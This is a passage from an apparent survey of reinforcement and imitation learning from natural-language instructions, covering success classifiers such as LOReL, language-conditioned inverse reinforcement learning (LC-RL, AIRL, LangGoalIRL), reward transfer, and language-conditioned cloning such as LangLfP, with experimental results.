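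Their classifier never looks at the screen. Its inputs are the sentence and 18 numbers, which give the fraction of time the player spent on each of the game's 18 actions. For negatives, it gets either a description of a different clip or a random set of fractions. The classifier's probability of "related" minus its probability of "unrelated" gives a potential φ between −1 and 1, and the agent receives a bonus for changes in it:

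bonus at step t = γ φ_t − φ_{t−1}

Here γ is the discount factor. This form, called potential-based shaping, stops the agent from collecting bonuses for their own sake. With γ = 0.99, raising φ from 0 to 0.8 gives a bonus of 0.792. If φ falls back to 0 on the next step, the agent loses 0.8, which is 0.792 after discounting, so the two amounts cancel. A policy that was best for the game's own reward remains best with the bonus added.

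On 15 tasks that rewarded agents only for reaching a goal position, agents completed an average of 903 episodes during training without the bonus and 1,529 with it, an increase of 69 per cent (the paper reports 60 per cent). Learning with the bonus was significantly faster on 11 tasks and slower on one.

The failures come from information missing from the sentences and the inputs. One route description included going left under the skulls but omitted the ladder down at the end, so the bonus discouraged moving down and gave no significant benefit. Descriptions with "jump" also worked badly, probably because players usually jump while moving left or right and use the same word for all three actions. A classifier given only actions also can't use "avoid the skulls". Cao, Ramachandra and Yu (2023) extended the method in *Temporal Video-Language Alignment Network for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement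 Learning*, and their agent completed tasks in the same game more often on average.

*PixL2R* (Goyal, Niekum and Mooney, 2020) replaced the action counts with video from three cameras and moved to a simulated robot arm. It needed only 520 descriptions for 1,300 videos of 13 tasks. Workers rarely mentioned anything except the object the robot handled, so a description of one video fitted all 100 videos of the same task. When a scene held several objects, the negative sentence described the task for another object in the scene. As with the narrated videos, this prevents the network from just checking whether the named object is there.

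They also changed the training target, because a yes/no label doesn't suit a clip that stops early, when the arm might still be heading for either of two objects. Under the new scheme, a matching clip that covers the first tenth of a video gets a target of 0.1, a mismatched one gets −0.1, and the targets grow to 1 and −1 for the full video. Adding this version to a hand-designed reward raised the average number of successes from 79 to 127. The yes/no version raised it to 102, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

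One variation ignored the order of the words and did no worse (138 successes), so knowing which words occurred was enough to identify these tasks. Another ignored the order of the frames and lost all of the gain (78 successes), since a window opening and a window closing contain much the same frames. The averages cover 16 of the 39 scenes, chosen because a hand-designed reward had already beaten a yes/no reward there. The other 23 were presumably either easy enough to learn without hints or too hard to learn with them.

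### Learning from a robot that was not attempting the task

All of these methods need either examples of success or an existing reward, and successful demonstrations are hard to collect on a real robot. *Learning Language-Conditioned Robot Behavior from Offline Data and Crowd-Sourced Annotation* (Nair, Mitchell and colleagues, 2021) instead used recordings of robots behaving badly or at random, and had people describe what had happened. LangLfP, an imitation system from 2020, also used descriptions written afterwards, but it learned to copy the recorded actions, so people had to steer the robot competently.

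Cloning random behaviour works poorly. Suppose, for example, that an arm can move left or right, and a random policy picks either with equal probability. The drawer ends up open in 3 per cent of the episodes that begin with a move left and 1 per cent of those that begin with a move right. Three quarters of the episodes described as "open the drawer" then began with a move left. A cloned policy that reproduces those proportions still goes the wrong way a quarter of the time. A policy that minimises squared error, as the cloning baseline in this study did, predicts the average action, which is a half-speed move left.

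The description itself is accurate, however badly the robot moved, because the drawer did open. Nair and colleagues therefore ignored the actions when learning the reward. Their method, LOReL, trains a classifier R(s₀, s, ℓ) on the first image of an episode, the current image and the sentence, to predict whether the change from one image to the other satisfies the sentence. It needs the first image because "move the mug right" describes a change and not a place. The loss has the same form as AGILE's:

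loss = −E[log R(s₀, s_T, ℓ)] − E[log(1 − R(s₀′, s_T′, ℓ′))]

The first average is over annotated episodes, where s_T is the final image, and the second is over negatives. Half of the negatives pair a sentence with the first and last images of an episode that has a different description, so that the classifier learns what the words mean. The others keep the right sentence but swap the two images, so that a drawer closing becomes a negative for "open the drawer". A pretrained language model, kept fixed, turns each sentence into a list of 768 numbers, which the classifier takes as input.

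LOReL chooses actions with a second network, which predicts future video frames from the current image and a series of actions. This network trains on all the recordings and needs no descriptions. In simulation, the planner generated 200 random sequences of 20 actions, predicted the final image for each, and scored those images with the classifier. It then drew new sequences resembling the best 10 per cent, repeated this for three rounds and carried out the highest-scoring sequence. Random data suits the video model because it shows the results of many different actions, including unhelpful ones.

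The simulated table had a drawer, a tap and two mugs. The training data were 50,000 episodes of random movement, each described by a program that compared the objects' positions before and after. On six tasks LOReL succeeded 56 per cent of the time, more than 25 percentage points above behaviour cloning, which had learned only the rough direction of each movement. The criteria were lenient, since moving a drawer or mug 2 centimetres the right way at any point counted as success.

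The best method using goal images, the main alternative to sentences, scored about 30 points lower than LOReL. A picture of an open drawer also shows the arm in a particular position, and a planner that compared pixels matched the arm's position and ignored the drawer. A sentence helps because it can describe the open drawer without specifying where the arm should be.

The classifier was trained only on template language, but it worked fairly well on people's own wording. When nine volunteers rephrased the commands ("spin nozzle left" for "turn faucet left"), the success rate fell from 56 to 46 per cent. Without the pretrained language model, it fell from 40 to 21 per cent.

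Later imitation methods have made up most of the difference on this dataset. In *LISA*, Garg, Vaidyanath and colleagues (2022) trained a policy that first picks one of a small set of learned skills and then imitates the actions that go with it. It reached 40 per cent from images, compared with 29.5 per cent for plain cloning. They suggest that separate skills keep different ways of doing a task apart, where a single policy would blend them. In *Dual-Process Atomic Skill Learning*, Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) reached 53 per cent on the original commands and 49 per cent on people's rephrasings, close to LOReL's 56 and 46. Although these figures come from separate studies, the gap in the 2021 comparison seems to reflect a weakness of simple cloning more than a limit on imitation.

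### The crowd-annotated robot

Nair and colleagues' real robot was an arm above a desk with drawers and a cabinet. They took 3,000 episodes from a concurrent project in which the robot was learning by trial and error. Crowdworkers wrote two descriptions of each episode, phrased as commands, without a template. They were told to describe only what the robot had achieved, so a failed attempt at one task became a correct example of another. If the robot tried to pick up a marker and missed, a correct description was "reach to the marker" or "grasp next to the marker".

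In nearly half the episodes the robot had done nothing that the workers could identify. The researchers dropped these and trained on the remaining 1,600. They then tested five skills, ten times each, with and without the swapped images among the negatives:

| Command | LOReL | Without swapped images |
|---|---|---|
| Open the left drawer | 90% | 30% |
| Open the right drawer | 40% | 0% |
| Move the stapler | 50% | 0% |
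| Reach the marker | 70% | 70% |
| Reach the cabinet | 80% | 80% |
| Average | 66% | 36% |

Ten trials give little evidence about any single skill, but the gap between the averages is too large to put down to chance. The swapped images helped on the three tasks that move an object but made no difference on the two that only involve reaching. Without them, the classifier can score well by detecting whether the right object is in view. In simulation, where the scene never changed and there were 50,000 episodes, removing them lowered success by only one percentage point, while removing the negative examples that used other descriptions lowered it from 56 to 27 per cent.

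Two other choices mattered about as much. Keeping the "do nothing" episodes reduced the robot's average to 26 per cent, and using a stricter definition of a positive reduced it to 32. The full method counts any image from the first quarter of an episode paired with any from the last quarter as a positive, which gives the classifier many more examples, though some are wrong. The robot experiment had no imitation baseline, so the evidence that LOReL beats cloning comes only from the simulator.

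### Manner, synonyms and sparse rewards

LOReL cannot learn "close the drawer slowly", because a slow close and a fast one can start and end with identical images. For the same reason, it cannot learn the four paths at the mug table. A less obvious case is "open and close the drawer", which appears 53 times in the crowd's descriptions, with or without "left". The drawer looks the same at the start and end of such an episode, so swapping the images gives the classifier almost the same pair with the opposite label. Nair and colleagues suggest training on whole clips, which would at least put the missing information in the input.

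LOReL treats any two sentences that differ as different tasks, so synonyms produce false negatives. For example, crowdworkers wrote "open the left drawer" 140 times and "open left drawer" 101 times. If all the descriptions of the 1,600 episodes stay in the pool, 4 to 5 per cent of the other-description negatives for "open left drawer" show the left drawer opening. By the formula for AGILE, that lowers the best possible score for a success from 1 to about 0.96, which has little effect on a planner that only compares scores. The effect would be much larger in a dataset with three tasks and twenty ways of phrasing each.

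The simulator's program made a related mistake. When several objects moved, it joined their descriptions with "and", so an episode labelled "open the drawer and move the black mug left" could serve as a negative example for "open the drawer".

Sparse rewards are the most general problem, because a good classifier outputs nearly zero until the task is nearly done. In LOReL's simulator, a reinforcement learning baseline that received 1 for the final state of a matching episode and 0 everywhere else barely learned. LOReL's planner handles this by comparing probabilities instead of applying a threshold, so it can choose an outcome scored 0.02 over one scored 0.01. The distance to an imagined goal arrangement and PixL2R's progress targets also provide a useful signal before the task is nearly done.

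Human labelling can be a bottleneck too. In *Grounding Natural Language Commands to StarCraft II Game States*, Waytowich, Barton and colleagues (2019) wanted 10,000 example states for each of five commands in a strategy game. They judged that labelling these by hand would be too much work, so they wrote rules to detect the states. This brings back the programming that a learned reward was supposed to avoid.

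Some recent reward models still make negative examples in the older ways. A model trained only on successes may give failures a high reward, so *ReWiND* (2025) plays part of a successful video backwards, making a robot that grasps a cup seem to drop it. *Robometer* (2026) uses both rewound videos and instructions from other tasks. *Dream2Reward* (2026) uses no negative examples. It learns from successful demonstrations how the scene should change next, and scores the actual change by how closely its direction and size match the prediction.

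## Neural inverse reinforcement learning from demonstrations and sentences (from 2019)

A success classifier learns only from the end of a demonstration. IRL uses the whole trajectory but requires solving a planning problem for every update. In 2019 Fu and colleagues made this practical by training in simulated houses small enough for exact planning. They believed that their method, language-conditioned reward learning (LC-RL), was the first to use image observations and deep neural networks in IRL with sentences.

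### One reward, many routes

The researchers use the command "go to the fruit bowl" to argue for learning a reward. The reward function can be little more than a fruit bowl detector, and the same detector works in every house. But the right first move from the front door may be left in one house and straight ahead in another, so a policy network that maps the command directly to movements has to both understand the words and plan a route through unfamiliar rooms. If it fails at either, the system fails. With a learned reward, the sentence only has to specify the goal, and the robot can work out the route once it is in the house.

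The argument assumes that the robot can plan or practise there. Fu and colleagues concede that a policy may be the better choice if time or safety concerns prevent this.

### Training in mapped houses

LC-RL applies the maximum entropy gradient to many tasks at once, with one shared network. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Pick a task at random, with its house, its demonstrations and its command ℓ.
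2. Using the map of the house, compute the best policy for the current reward by dynamic programming, and from it the visit frequencies v(s, a).
3. Change the network's weights in the direction Σ [d(s, a) − v(s, a)] ∇r(o(s), a, ℓ), with d(s, a) again the demonstrator's frequencies.

The new symbol o(s) is the view from state s, where a state consists of a grid position, a direction and an object's location. The reward is defined on views so that it applies wherever the bowl is visible. A reward defined on positions would be useless in other houses, because the same grid position may be a kitchen in one house and a corridor in another.

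This is also why the method needs known dynamics only during training, when the second step requires information about where every action leads. The trained network needs only a picture and a command, so an engineer could train it in mapped buildings, such as a laboratory, and then use an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to optimise the reward in an unmapped building.

The picture is a panorama of four small views, one in each compass direction. A convolutional network processes each view and keeps only the strongest response of each filter, so a bowl in the corner counts as much as one in the middle. Adding the results for the four views gives a list of 32 numbers. A recurrent network reads the command and produces another 32. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry lets the command strengthen or weaken visual features. For example, the word "cup" can keep a feature that responds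 to cups and suppress one that responds to beds. A final small network converts the product into a single reward.

When the researchers tried alternative designs, keeping the strongest responses mattered more than multiplying the two lists. Replacing the step that keeps the strongest responses with a fully connected layer lowered success on the training tasks from 67 to 53 per cent, while joining the lists end to end instead of multiplying them lowered it only to 66.

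Each pixel held the simulator's label for the object it showed, one of 61 classes, rather than a colour. The input therefore nearly included the bowl detector, and the network mostly had to learn which label each noun meant.

### New houses, with a planner and without

The dataset has 1,413 tasks in 76 house layouts, about half of the form "go to X" and half "move X to Y". Fu and colleagues trained on 1,004 of the tasks. They kept 236 for testing on new combinations of objects and places in the training houses, and 173 for testing in new houses. For each training task, a program computed the optimal policy from the true reward and sampled 10 demonstrations from it, and a grammar generated the command. The demonstrations therefore fit the assumptions of the maximum entropy model exactly.

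The table gives success rates in per cent. "True-reward regression" trains the same network on the simulator's real reward, which shows how well the network could do with perfect supervision. Adversarial imitation trains a policy to be indistinguishable from the demonstrator, and here it used LC-RL's exact planner.

| Method | Training tasks | New tasks, same houses | New houses |
|---|---|---|---|
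| True-reward regression | 86.1 | 74.1 | 65.7 |
| LC-RL | 66.9 | 51.9 | 36.4 |
| Adversarial imitation, exact planner | 66.9 | 49.8 | 28.3 |
| AGILE | 18.0 | 16.8 | 15.1 |
| Behaviour cloning | 40.3 | 19.6 | 8.5 |

The large gap between LC-RL and cloning overstates the advantage of learning a reward. When Fu and colleagues tested LC-RL, the planner had a complete map of the new house, whereas the cloned policy had to act in a house it had never seen. The policy also saw only its current view and had no memory, so it couldn't tell which way to turn if, for example, it was in a corridor from which the cup wasn't visible. It succeeded on only 40 per cent of the tasks it had trained on, even though it learned from the exact probabilities of the optimal actions.

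Adversarial imitation is a fairer comparison, because both it and LC-RL used the planner in training and testing. The two methods tied on the training tasks, and LC-RL did better in new houses by 8 percentage points, or about 14 of the 173 tasks. The lead is modest but in the direction that theory predicts.

Apart from mistaking one object or place for another, LC-RL's most common error was to reward the agent for reaching the destination even when it had not put the object down. This may be because the network's inputs did not include whether the agent was holding anything. Some commands were also ambiguous, for example because a house can have two beds.

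These results all come from the exact planner. The intended use was an unmapped house, so Fu and colleagues also optimised the learned rewards with a deep Q-network (DQN), a standard algorithm that learns the value of each action by trial and error. In new houses, success collapsed:

| Reward | Exact planner | DQN with shaping | DQN alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| LC-RL | 36.4% | 14.9% | 8.0% |
| True-reward regression | 65.7% | 57.5% | 9.2% |

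The last column shows a failure of exploration. An agent has 30 steps to complete a task, and one that moves at random almost never does, so it rarely finds the reward. Even the regressed reward helped it little. A shaping bonus was then added, with the best total reward attainable from each state as its potential. With the bonus, the regressed reward worked nearly as well as it did with the planner, but LC-RL's reward did not, so the learned reward must itself be flawed.

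Fu and colleagues attribute this to noise in the learned reward. Suppose the reward is 10 at the bowl, 20 steps away, and a spurious 0.1 at a spot by the door. With a discount factor of 0.99, the bowl is worth 8.2 from the door, and standing on the spot for all 30 steps is worth 2.6. A planner compares the two values and goes to the bowl. IRL does little to remove the 0.1, because the gradient depends only on state visits and the 0.1 hardly changes the best policy's visits. But an agent that learns by trial and error and has never reached the bowl has found only the reward by the door, so it stays there.

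As tested, LC-RL needed a map of the house to learn rewards. The shaping bonus does not remove this need, because computing it takes the same knowledge of the dynamics as the planner does. Fu and colleagues expected better exploration methods to close the gap.

### Learning the reward and the policy together

Exact planning also limits training to small grids. Adversarial methods avoid exact planning by alternating small updates to the policy and the reward, instead of solving a full planning problem each time the reward changes.

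*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced the first widely used version, GAIL. It starts from the result that, if the reward function in ordinary IRL can take any form, inferring and then optimising it produces a policy that takes each action in each state exactly as often as the demonstrator. Someone who only wants the policy can therefore match those frequencies directly. GAIL does this with a discriminator D(s, a), a classifier that estimates the probability that a state and action came from the demonstrator rather than the learner. The algorithm runs the current policy, updates D to tell the two sources apart, and then updates the policy towards actions that D classifies as the demonstrator's.

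Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. On the hardest, making a humanoid figure run, GAIL matched the expert with every amount of data they tried, while behavioral cloning never got above 60 per cent of the expert's performance. Cloning did better on a simple reaching task. GAIL needs few demonstrations but a great deal of interaction with the environment, about as much as reinforcement learning with the true reward.

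When GAIL succeeds, the learner is indistinguishable from the demonstrator, so the discriminator D is 0.5 for every state and action. That is a good outcome for imitation, but a constant function gives a policy no guidance in a new house. This is the theoretical reason to expect adversarial imitation to do worse than LC-RL in new houses, which it did.

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, changed the discriminator so that a reward survives. In their method, AIRL, it has the form

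D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a | s))

where π is the current policy and f is a learned function. Suppose the demonstrator turns left at a junction 80 per cent of the time, and the policy has learned to do the same. D is again 0.5 for both turns, but that now requires exp f to equal the policy's probability, so f is log 0.8 = −0.22 for left and log 0.2 = −1.61 for right. The preference for left remains in f after D has become flat. The method also avoids computing Z, the sum over all trajectories in the maximum entropy model, because the policy's own trajectories serve as the sample for estimating it.

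Unfortunately, f records that the demonstrator went left, not why. If the left turn led to the goal only because a wall blocked the right, f still favours left after someone moves the wall. AIRL therefore splits it into two parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γ h(s′) − h(s)

The terms in h have the same form as potential-based shaping, with s′ as the next state. They can absorb whatever depends on the training layout, such as how much closer a move brings the agent to the goal, leaving the reward in g. Fu, Luo and Levine proved that g recovers the true reward up to a constant if the environment is deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state. They also proved that a reward can carry over to all possible dynamics only if it does not depend on the action.

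Their experiments agree with the theory. In a maze whose opening moved from one side to the other after training, only the version of AIRL with a state-only reward consistently reached the goal. Versions that also took the action as input rewarded the agent for following the old path into the wall. In a second test, they disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot. After retraining with the state-only reward, it crawled forwards and scored 130, compared with 316 for the true reward. The policy from GAIL, transferred directly, scored −59. However, leaving the action out of the reward lowered the score when the environment stayed the same. On Half-Cheetah, a running task, the state-only version scored 892 and the unrestricted version 1,839.

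### Directions through real buildings

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Goals*, Zhou and Small (2020) combined AIRL with human-written sentences. They tested their method, LangGoalIRL, on Room-to-Room, a navigation dataset built from panoramic photographs of 90 real buildings. An agent moves between fixed viewpoints and succeeds if it stops within 3 metres of the goal. The dataset has 7,189 routes, each with three instructions written by crowdworkers. The instructions average 29 words and describe the route as well as the destination, for example "Head indoors and take the hallway to the living room."

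Zhou and Small trained on 14,025 instructions covering 61 buildings. They tested on 1,020 other instructions from the same "seen" buildings and on 2,349 from 11 "unseen" ones.

LangGoalIRL adds the instruction as an input to AIRL's discriminator and to both parts of f. The part used as the reward, g(s, a, ℓ), also takes the action as an input, so it lacks the state-only form that transfers to new dynamics. An attention mechanism weights the words by their relevance to what the agent has seen so far. At the end of a hallway, it can emphasise "turn right" over the rest of the 29 words. The policy learns by soft actor-critic, which stores past attempts and learns from them repeatedly, so it needs fewer new ones.

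This basic version reached 44.9 per cent in seen buildings and 30.8 per cent in unseen ones, while cloning with the same policy network reached 44.5 and 30.0. These differences are smaller than the variation between training runs, so adversarial IRL by itself gained almost nothing from a million interactions with the simulator.

### Instructions from a generator

Zhou and Small got their improvement from a second network, which generates instructions for trajectories. They trained it on the demonstrations with the inputs and outputs reversed. Because people describe the same route in many ways, the generator also takes random numbers as input, which can vary the wording. Its instructions are fluent but sometimes incomplete. For a route that a person described as going through a bedroom into a bathroom, the generator left out the bedroom.

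LangGoalIRL uses the generated sentences in three ways:

- **Expert goal relabelling** writes two more instructions for every human demonstration, and treats each new pair as a demonstration.
- **Hindsight goal relabelling** describes the routes that the policy itself has taken. If the agent sets out for the kitchen and ends up by the pool, the route is a negative example for the kitchen instruction and, with its new description, a positive example for the discriminator.
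- **Hindsight goal sampling** gives the generated descriptions back to the policy as instructions to practise on. The agent's new attempts get descriptions in turn, so the supply of instructions grows more varied.

An ablation, which tests the method with parts removed, shows that they work only in combination. These are the success rates in seen buildings:

| Strategies in use | Success |
|---|---|
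| None | 44.9% |
| Expert relabelling | 45.0% |
| Hindsight relabelling | 42.7% |
| Hindsight sampling | 39.9% |
| Expert relabelling and hindsight sampling | 44.4% |
| Hindsight relabelling and hindsight sampling | 50.3% |
| Expert and hindsight relabelling | 50.4% |
| All three | 53.0% |

Hindsight relabelling contributes most, since removing it from the full method lowers performance by 8.6 percentage points, but using it alone makes performance worse. When it is used alone, generated sentences appear only among the positives, so the discriminator can recognise them and give them a high reward whatever the agent does. With either of the other strategies, the agent also attempts generated instructions, so these appear among the negatives too and a generated sentence no longer marks an example as positive.

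Hindsight sampling has the opposite problem when used alone. The policy is trained on sentences that never appear in the discriminator's positive examples, so the rewards for those sentences are unreliable.

Hindsight experience replay, an older reinforcement learning technique, relabels failed attempts for the policy instead of the discriminator. Here it added little on its own (46.4 per cent success) and slightly lowered the full method's score. Zhou and Small point out that it is meant for sparse rewards, and AIRL's rewards are not sparse. Combined only with hindsight relabelling, it reduced success to 10 per cent, because the policy was then learning from the sentences that the discriminator overrated.

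In unseen buildings, the full method had a success rate of 35.7 per cent. Self-supervised practice in those buildings raised this to 49.1 per cent after another million interactions. The practice requires access to the buildings but no new demonstrations or instructions from people. Zhou and Small first used behavioural cloning to train a policy that ignores instructions and moves as the demonstrators tended to move. This policy recorded 15,000 routes in the new buildings, the generator described them, and LangGoalIRL trained on the pairs of routes and descriptions as if they were demonstrations.

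The extra routes have to be plausible to help. Training on 15,000 routes from an agent that picked unvisited viewpoints at random gave a success rate of 34.7 per cent, no better than without the extra training. The number of routes mattered less, since 5,000 plausible ones already gave 45.2 per cent. In seen buildings, 20,000 extra routes raised the score by barely a point, so most of the benefit seems to come from becoming familiar with the building.

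### Do rewards transfer better than policies?

The belief that rewards generalise better than policies is older than either study, and *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) credits it to Stuart Russell. *EvIL* (Sapora, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) adds that a reward can take far fewer numbers to represent than a policy. On a road map with 1,000 junctions and three roads at each, a reward takes 3,000 numbers, and a planner can use them to find a route to any junction. A table of actions for every start and destination takes 3 million. The 2026 textbook by Gammelli and colleagues still presents IRL as the more generalisable choice.

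The simulated houses appear to support this belief and Room-to-Room to contradict it. Zhou and Small included a version of LC-RL among their baselines, and it did worse than cloning, with 35.9 per cent against 44.5 in seen buildings and 21.6 against 30.0 in unseen ones. But the two studies tested different things:

| | LC-RL in simulated houses | LC-RL (sampling) on Room-to-Room |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | Goals, from a template | Routes, written by people |
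| How the reward was trained | Exact planning | AIRL with soft actor-critic |
| What acted in the new building | A planner with a map, using the learned reward | The trained policy, unchanged |
| What the cloned rival could use | The current view | Everything seen so far, with attention over the words |

The third row matters most. In the simulated houses, a planner used the learned reward to compute a new policy for each test house. On Room-to-Room, the trained policy ran unchanged in unseen buildings, without further use of the reward. That experiment therefore compares two ways of training a policy and cannot show whether the reward would have transferred.

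A more ordinary explanation for the LC-RL baseline's poor score is that it lacked attention. It concatenated the instruction and the view, while the cloned policy could pick out the relevant words. With attention added, the baseline becomes the basic version of LangGoalIRL, which did as well as cloning. The instructions also help a policy, because "turn right and walk down the hallway" supplies the plan that "go to the cup" leaves out. Success then depends much less on the planning for which LC-RL needed a map.

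Self-supervised practice is closer to the original argument, since the agent learns in the new building from a learned reward. However, LangGoalIRL also retrained the reward there on thousands of new pairs, and Zhou and Small did not clone a policy from the same pairs. A policy might well have benefited from them too. They cite a 2019 model by Tan, Yu and Bansal that trained on machine-written instructions for shortest paths and reached 64.5 per cent in unseen buildings. That model had information that LangGoalIRL did not, including the best action at every point in training. Zhou and Small report that without such extras, it does no better than their cloning baseline.

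The cleanest test with language is still Bahdanau and colleagues' experiment with immovable blocks, where retraining the agent on AGILE's frozen reward recovered a little over a third of the drop in success rate.

Work without language has since clarified when a reward transfers. One condition is whether the reward depends only on the state. The 2017 result on state-only rewards favors LC-RL's design, because its network, as described, takes a view and a command but no action. LangGoalIRL's reward also depends on the action, and rewards of that form failed to transfer in the maze. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) examines how well transferable rewards work with soft actor-critic, the algorithm LangGoalIRL uses, and proposes a hybrid procedure for transfer.

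Sapora and colleagues found another problem with adversarial training, which occurs even when the environment stays the same. They took the final rewards from a standard adversarial method and used them to train new policies from scratch, in the same simulated bodies that had produced the demonstrations. The new policies stopped improving well below the expert's level, and on the four-legged robot they ended with a negative score. During adversarial training the reward only has to correct the current policy, so by the end it may have lost the information needed to train a new policy from scratch. This resembles the problem with LC-RL's rewards, which worked for a planner but misled a DQN agent that started with no training.

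As remedies, Sapora and colleagues keep the trajectories of all earlier policies as training data, average several discriminators, and restart the policy at random intervals. They then add a shaping term that makes the reward easier to learn from. With these changes, retraining on the learned reward beat cloning in bodies with different limb lengths and when 5 per cent of actions were random. Finding the shaping term required training 64 policies in each of 300 rounds, which is practical only in a simulator.

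Even a well-trained reward may fail in a new environment if the training environments were too similar. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe an example with two states, in which an expert who wants to be in state 1 gives demonstrations in two environments. Actions have no effect in the first environment and almost none in the second. The exact opposite of the true reward explains both sets of demonstrations nearly perfectly, because the expert had hardly any influence over which state it ended up in. In a third environment where actions do matter, a learner with that reward heads for the wrong state.

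An earlier criterion counted the two environments as different enough to identify the reward, but it applies only when the expert's policy is known perfectly. With a finite number of demonstrations, the environments must differ by a large enough margin. Demonstrations from a single environment guarantee transfer only to small changes in the dynamics. Villin and colleagues studied a learner that chooses the environments in which the expert demonstrates. They proved in 2026 that the number of demonstrations this learner needs does not necessarily grow with the number of available environments. LC-RL probably benefited from variety in its environments, because a single network had to fit demonstrations from dozens of floor plans.

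Errors in the reward also carry over into the robot's policy. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) compares two procedures for offline data. The usual one estimates the reward from demonstrations and then treats it as fixed in the new environment, so errors in the reward cause roughly proportional errors in the new policy. Solving for the reward and the new policy jointly cancels this direct effect and leaves only higher-order terms, although other sampling errors remain. The joint procedure needs data from the new environment before the reward is final, so it loses some of the convenience of learning a reward once and using it anywhere.

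If the agent can retrain, the old policy seems to add little. In *BC-IRL* (2023), new policies trained on a transferred reward did about as well as old policies fine-tuned on it, except in the hardest setting, where keeping the old policy helped slightly. If the agent cannot retrain, it needs a planner and a map to use a reward. Otherwise it has to rely on the old policy, which may no longer work. In one example in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025), a cloned policy behaved more or less meaninglessly when moved to a new environment.

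So the choice depends largely on how much the agent can practice in the new environment. LangGoalIRL's million interactions in its 11 unseen buildings took place in a simulator. A real robot making one move per second would need almost 12 days for that many, and would follow instructions badly for much of that time.

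## Imitation policies that take sentences as input (from 2020)

Much of the work since 2020 learns no reward at all, which suits robots that cannot practise or plan in each new place. The usual method is language-conditioned behaviour cloning, which adds the sentence ℓ to the inputs of an ordinary cloned policy:

maximise Σ log π(a_t | s_t, ℓ)

The sum runs over every step t of every demonstration. If the policy outputs a single movement instead of a probability for each possible movement, training usually minimises the squared distance between the output and the demonstrated movement.

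Because the objective covers every step, a sentence can affect how the robot moves as well as where it ends up. A cloned policy can learn "close the drawer slowly", which LOReL's classifier could not because it was given only two images. However, using the sentence improves a policy's score only as far as it helps predict the next action. If the camera image is enough to predict the action, a policy can score nearly as well without the sentence.

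### Pouring a little or all of it

In *Language-Conditioned Imitation Learning for Robot Manipulation Tasks*, Stepputtis, Campbell and colleagues (2020) taught a simulated arm to pick up a cup and pour from it into a bowl. The bowls came in five colours, two sizes and two shapes. A command such as "pour a little into the red bowl" specified the target and the amount.

Five graduate students watched videos of the arm and wrote 200 commands. The researchers turned these into templates with interchangeable synonyms, which a program could use to generate 99,864 different sentences. The program used only the adjectives needed to identify the target, so it called a bowl "the red bowl" if no other bowl was red. The training set had 40,000 sentence-movement pairs.

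A pretrained detector first lists the objects on the table. The network scores how well each object matches the sentence and converts the scores into weights that add up to one. For "the red bowl", most of the weight should go to that bowl. A controller receives the weighted average of the objects' features and an encoding of the full sentence, including "a little". It predicts the whole movement of the arm's seven joints and revises the prediction at every step.

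The arm completed both steps 84 per cent of the time in 100 new scenes. When four new users wrote 160 commands in their own words, success fell to 64 per cent. Most failures were in pouring, where success fell from 85 to 69 per cent, while success in picking up the cup fell from 98 to 93 per cent.

The 200 human sentences were easy to collect, but the method also relied on information from the simulator. A network trained only to reproduce the movements completed 28 per cent of the tasks. Adding a loss that trained it to identify the object each sentence referred to raised this to 51 per cent, and three further losses on the controller raised it to 84 per cent. With those three losses but without the object labels, it completed none. Someone would have to supply these labels for recordings of a real table. The method also needed a lot of data. Its success rate was only 10 per cent with 5,000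 training pairs and 59 per cent with 20,000.

### Describing play after the fact

Lynch and Sermanet (2020), in *Language Conditioned Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data*, presented LangLfP, a method that learns from play, without object labels or assigned tasks. Operators remotely controlled a simulated arm at a desk with a sliding door, a drawer, a block and three buttons, and did whatever the objects allowed. An earlier project had recorded about seven hours of this play to train LfP, a policy that takes a picture of the goal as its instruction.

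Any stretch of play demonstrates how to get from its first frame to its last, so the last frame can serve as a goal image with no human labelling. Cutting the recording at every possible point gives about 10 million overlapping windows. For 10,000 of them, annotators watched a looping clip of one to two seconds, with its first and last frames alongside, and typed a one-sentence instruction, in their own words, that would lead from the first frame to the last. Examples include "press the red button and then release it" and "do nothing".

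Lynch and Sermanet call their training procedure multicontext imitation learning, because it combines datasets that describe tasks in different ways. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Draw one batch of windows with their final frames, and another batch of captioned windows with their sentences.
2. Encode each final frame as a list of 32 numbers, z, using an image encoder g. Encode each sentence as a list of the same length, using a sentence encoder e.
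3. Give every z to the same policy π(a | s, z) and compute how probable it makes the recorded actions.
4. Average the results for the two batches, and update the policy and both encoders together.

The objective is thus:

maximise ½ × mean over play of Σ log π(a_t | s_t, g(final frame)) + ½ × mean over captioned windows of Σ log π(a_t | s_t, e(ℓ))

The policy can learn most of its motor control from the first term, so the sentence encoder only has to map "open the drawer" to values of z that already make the policy open the drawer. The objective doesn't directly compare the two encoders' outputs, but because the encoders share a policy, the easy solution is for them to give similar outputs for the same task.

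People also reach the same goal in different ways, and an average of those ways may not work. So during training, another network condenses each window into a "plan", a code for how the operator reached the goal, and the policy takes this plan as an extra input. At test time, the robot samples a plan that suits the current view and the instruction.

Lynch and Sermanet tested policies on 18 tasks, both individually and in 925 sequences of four, using instructions written by people. They trained the comparison policy, LangBC, on 100 purposeful demonstrations of each task, with captions also written by people. For "Restricted LangLfP", they cut the play data from seven hours to one and a half, the same amount of data as LangBC had.

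| Method | Training recordings | Instruction | Single tasks | Four in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangBC | Task demonstrations, 1.5 hours | Sentence | 20.0% | 7.1% |
| Restricted LangLfP | Play, 1.5 hours | Sentence | 47.1% | 25.0% |
| LfP | Play, 7 hours | Goal image | 66.4% | 53.0% |
| LangLfP | Play, 7 hours | Sentence | 68.6% | 52.1% |
| LangLfP with pretrained text encoder | Play, 7 hours | Sentence | 74.1% | 61.8% |

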